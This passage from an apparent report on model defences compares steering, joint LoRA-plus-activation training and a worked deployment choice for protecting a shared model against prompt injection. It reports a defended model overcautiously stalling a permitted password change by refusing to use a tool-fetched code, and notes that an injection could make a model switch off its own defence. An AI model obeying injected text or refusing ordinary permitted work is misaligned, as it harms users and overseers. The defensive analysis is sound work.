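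Preventative steering takes little more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, apart from the runs needed to choose the steering strength. The finished model has only ordinary weights, so nobody can switch off the protection by deleting a vector. But the developer has to know in advance which trait to prevent.

### Training weights and activation shifts together

Adila and colleagues worked out when small weight changes and activation shifts are equivalent, and also trained both at once. The two can do more together because a layer adds its input, x, to what it computes, F(x), so its output is x + F(x). Suppose the best output is 2x + F(x). Retraining the last matrix in F can rescale F(x) but can't double x. A shift that rescales the whole output can double x, but it also doubles F(x). With both, the retrained matrix can halve F(x) and the shift can then double the whole output, which gives 2(x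 + F(x)/2) = 2x + F(x).

Simply training a LoRA and a shift together brought little benefit, because both learned nearly the same directions. Adila and colleagues therefore remove the part of the shift that lies in the LoRA's output directions. For example, if the LoRA can change only the first coordinate and the shift is (3, 4), the shift becomes (0, 4).

The largest reported gain, 3.8 points, matches the result for Llama 3.2 1B on yes-or-no reading questions, where training the shift and a rank-8 LoRA together reached 88.5%, compared with 84.7% for the LoRA alone. The shift alone reached 86.2%, so the gain over the better of the two was 2.3 points. Across three models and three tasks, joint training beat both of its parts in six of nine cases, and its average gain over the better part in all nine was 0.6 points. A rank-16 LoRA, with slightly more trained parameters than the combination,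 reached 88.4% in the case with the largest gain and had a slightly higher average than the combination across all nine.

Joint training is therefore more expressive in theory, but a larger LoRA may work as well in practice. The tests measured task accuracy, not safety or performance under distribution shift. Joint training is also less suitable for anyone who wants to turn steering on and off, because the weights have learned to work with it on.

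### A worked choice for one model with many customers

Suppose a company serves a frozen eight-billion-parameter model to 200 customers, 20 of whom need protection from prompt injection because they use it to process emails and documents from strangers. The company can add a five-token soft prompt, load a LoRA adapter or retrain all the weights. The storage figures are based on two bytes per number and an adapter of 27 million values.

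| | Soft prompt | LoRA adapter | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 41 kilobytes | 54 megabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Turning it off | Omit it from a request | Omit it from a request, if the server keeps adapters separate | Send the request to another copy of the model |
| Who can remove it | The company, or anyone running their own copy | The same, unless the company merges it into the weights | Anyone with the weights, by retraining or using the original model |
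| After a model update | Repeat the security tests and often the training | Repeat the tests and usually the training | Repeat the training and test every customer's uses |

Training requirements differ less than storage requirements, since a soft prompt takes about as long to train as a LoRA. Full retraining needs more memory, but its main drawback is that it changes the model for everyone. The company would have to either run two full models or impose the new one on 180 customers who gain little from it.

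Suppose the service handles a million requests a day, a tenth of them with untrusted documents. If a defence makes the model fail one extra task in a hundred, as RAISED did, applying it to every request causes 10,000 extra failures a day, and applying it only to requests with untrusted documents causes 1,000. With the seven-point loss of SecAlign++, the figures are 70,000 and 7,000. Applying the defence selectively therefore matters more than choosing between two good adapters.

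The company should start with the LoRA adapter. On the Llama models in the DefensiveToken study, LoRA stopped far more optimised injections than soft tokens did, and the extra storage is acceptable for one shared adapter. The order was different on Falcon3, so the company should train both on the same data and attack both before deciding. If they perform equally, or if the server can't load adapters, a soft prompt would be better. It is also a sensible stopgap while the company trains an adapter against a new attack. Retraining makes more sense for behaviour that every customer needs, such as refusing dangerous requests.

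Some customers may already have their own adapters. Ostermann and colleagues note that combining several LoRAs cleanly is still difficult, so the company can't assume that its protection will still work alongside a customer's adapter. It would have to test the protection with each adapter, or train it on top of the customer's version of the model. A soft prompt is easier to add but needs the same test, because the customer's adapter changes the model that the prompt was trained for.

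The server should automatically load the protective adapter whenever any part of a request comes from outside, including web pages and the results of software tools. Customers could ask the company to change this rule for their account, but the model should have no tool that changes it, because a prompt injection could then make the model turn off its own defence.

After the base model is updated, the company should develop new attacks against the updated model and its defence together, since old attack strings may fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. A soft prompt may still work after a light update but fail on a new model, and an adapter may not fit if the layers have changed size. Tests of a soft prompt should include the longest documents that customers send.

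The company also has to check that the protected model still finishes legitimate work. Dhouib and colleagues describe two models that were told to change a password without further help from the user. The undefended model fetched the verification code with its tools and completed the change. The defended model stopped and asked the user for the code, apparently because it had learned not to act on guidance from a tool. That behaviour would pass an attack test, so only a test of ordinary tasks would reveal the fault.

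Even the best of these options will let some injections through, so the company should also limit what the model can do, for instance by using ordinary software to block payments or messages that the user's request didn't authorise.
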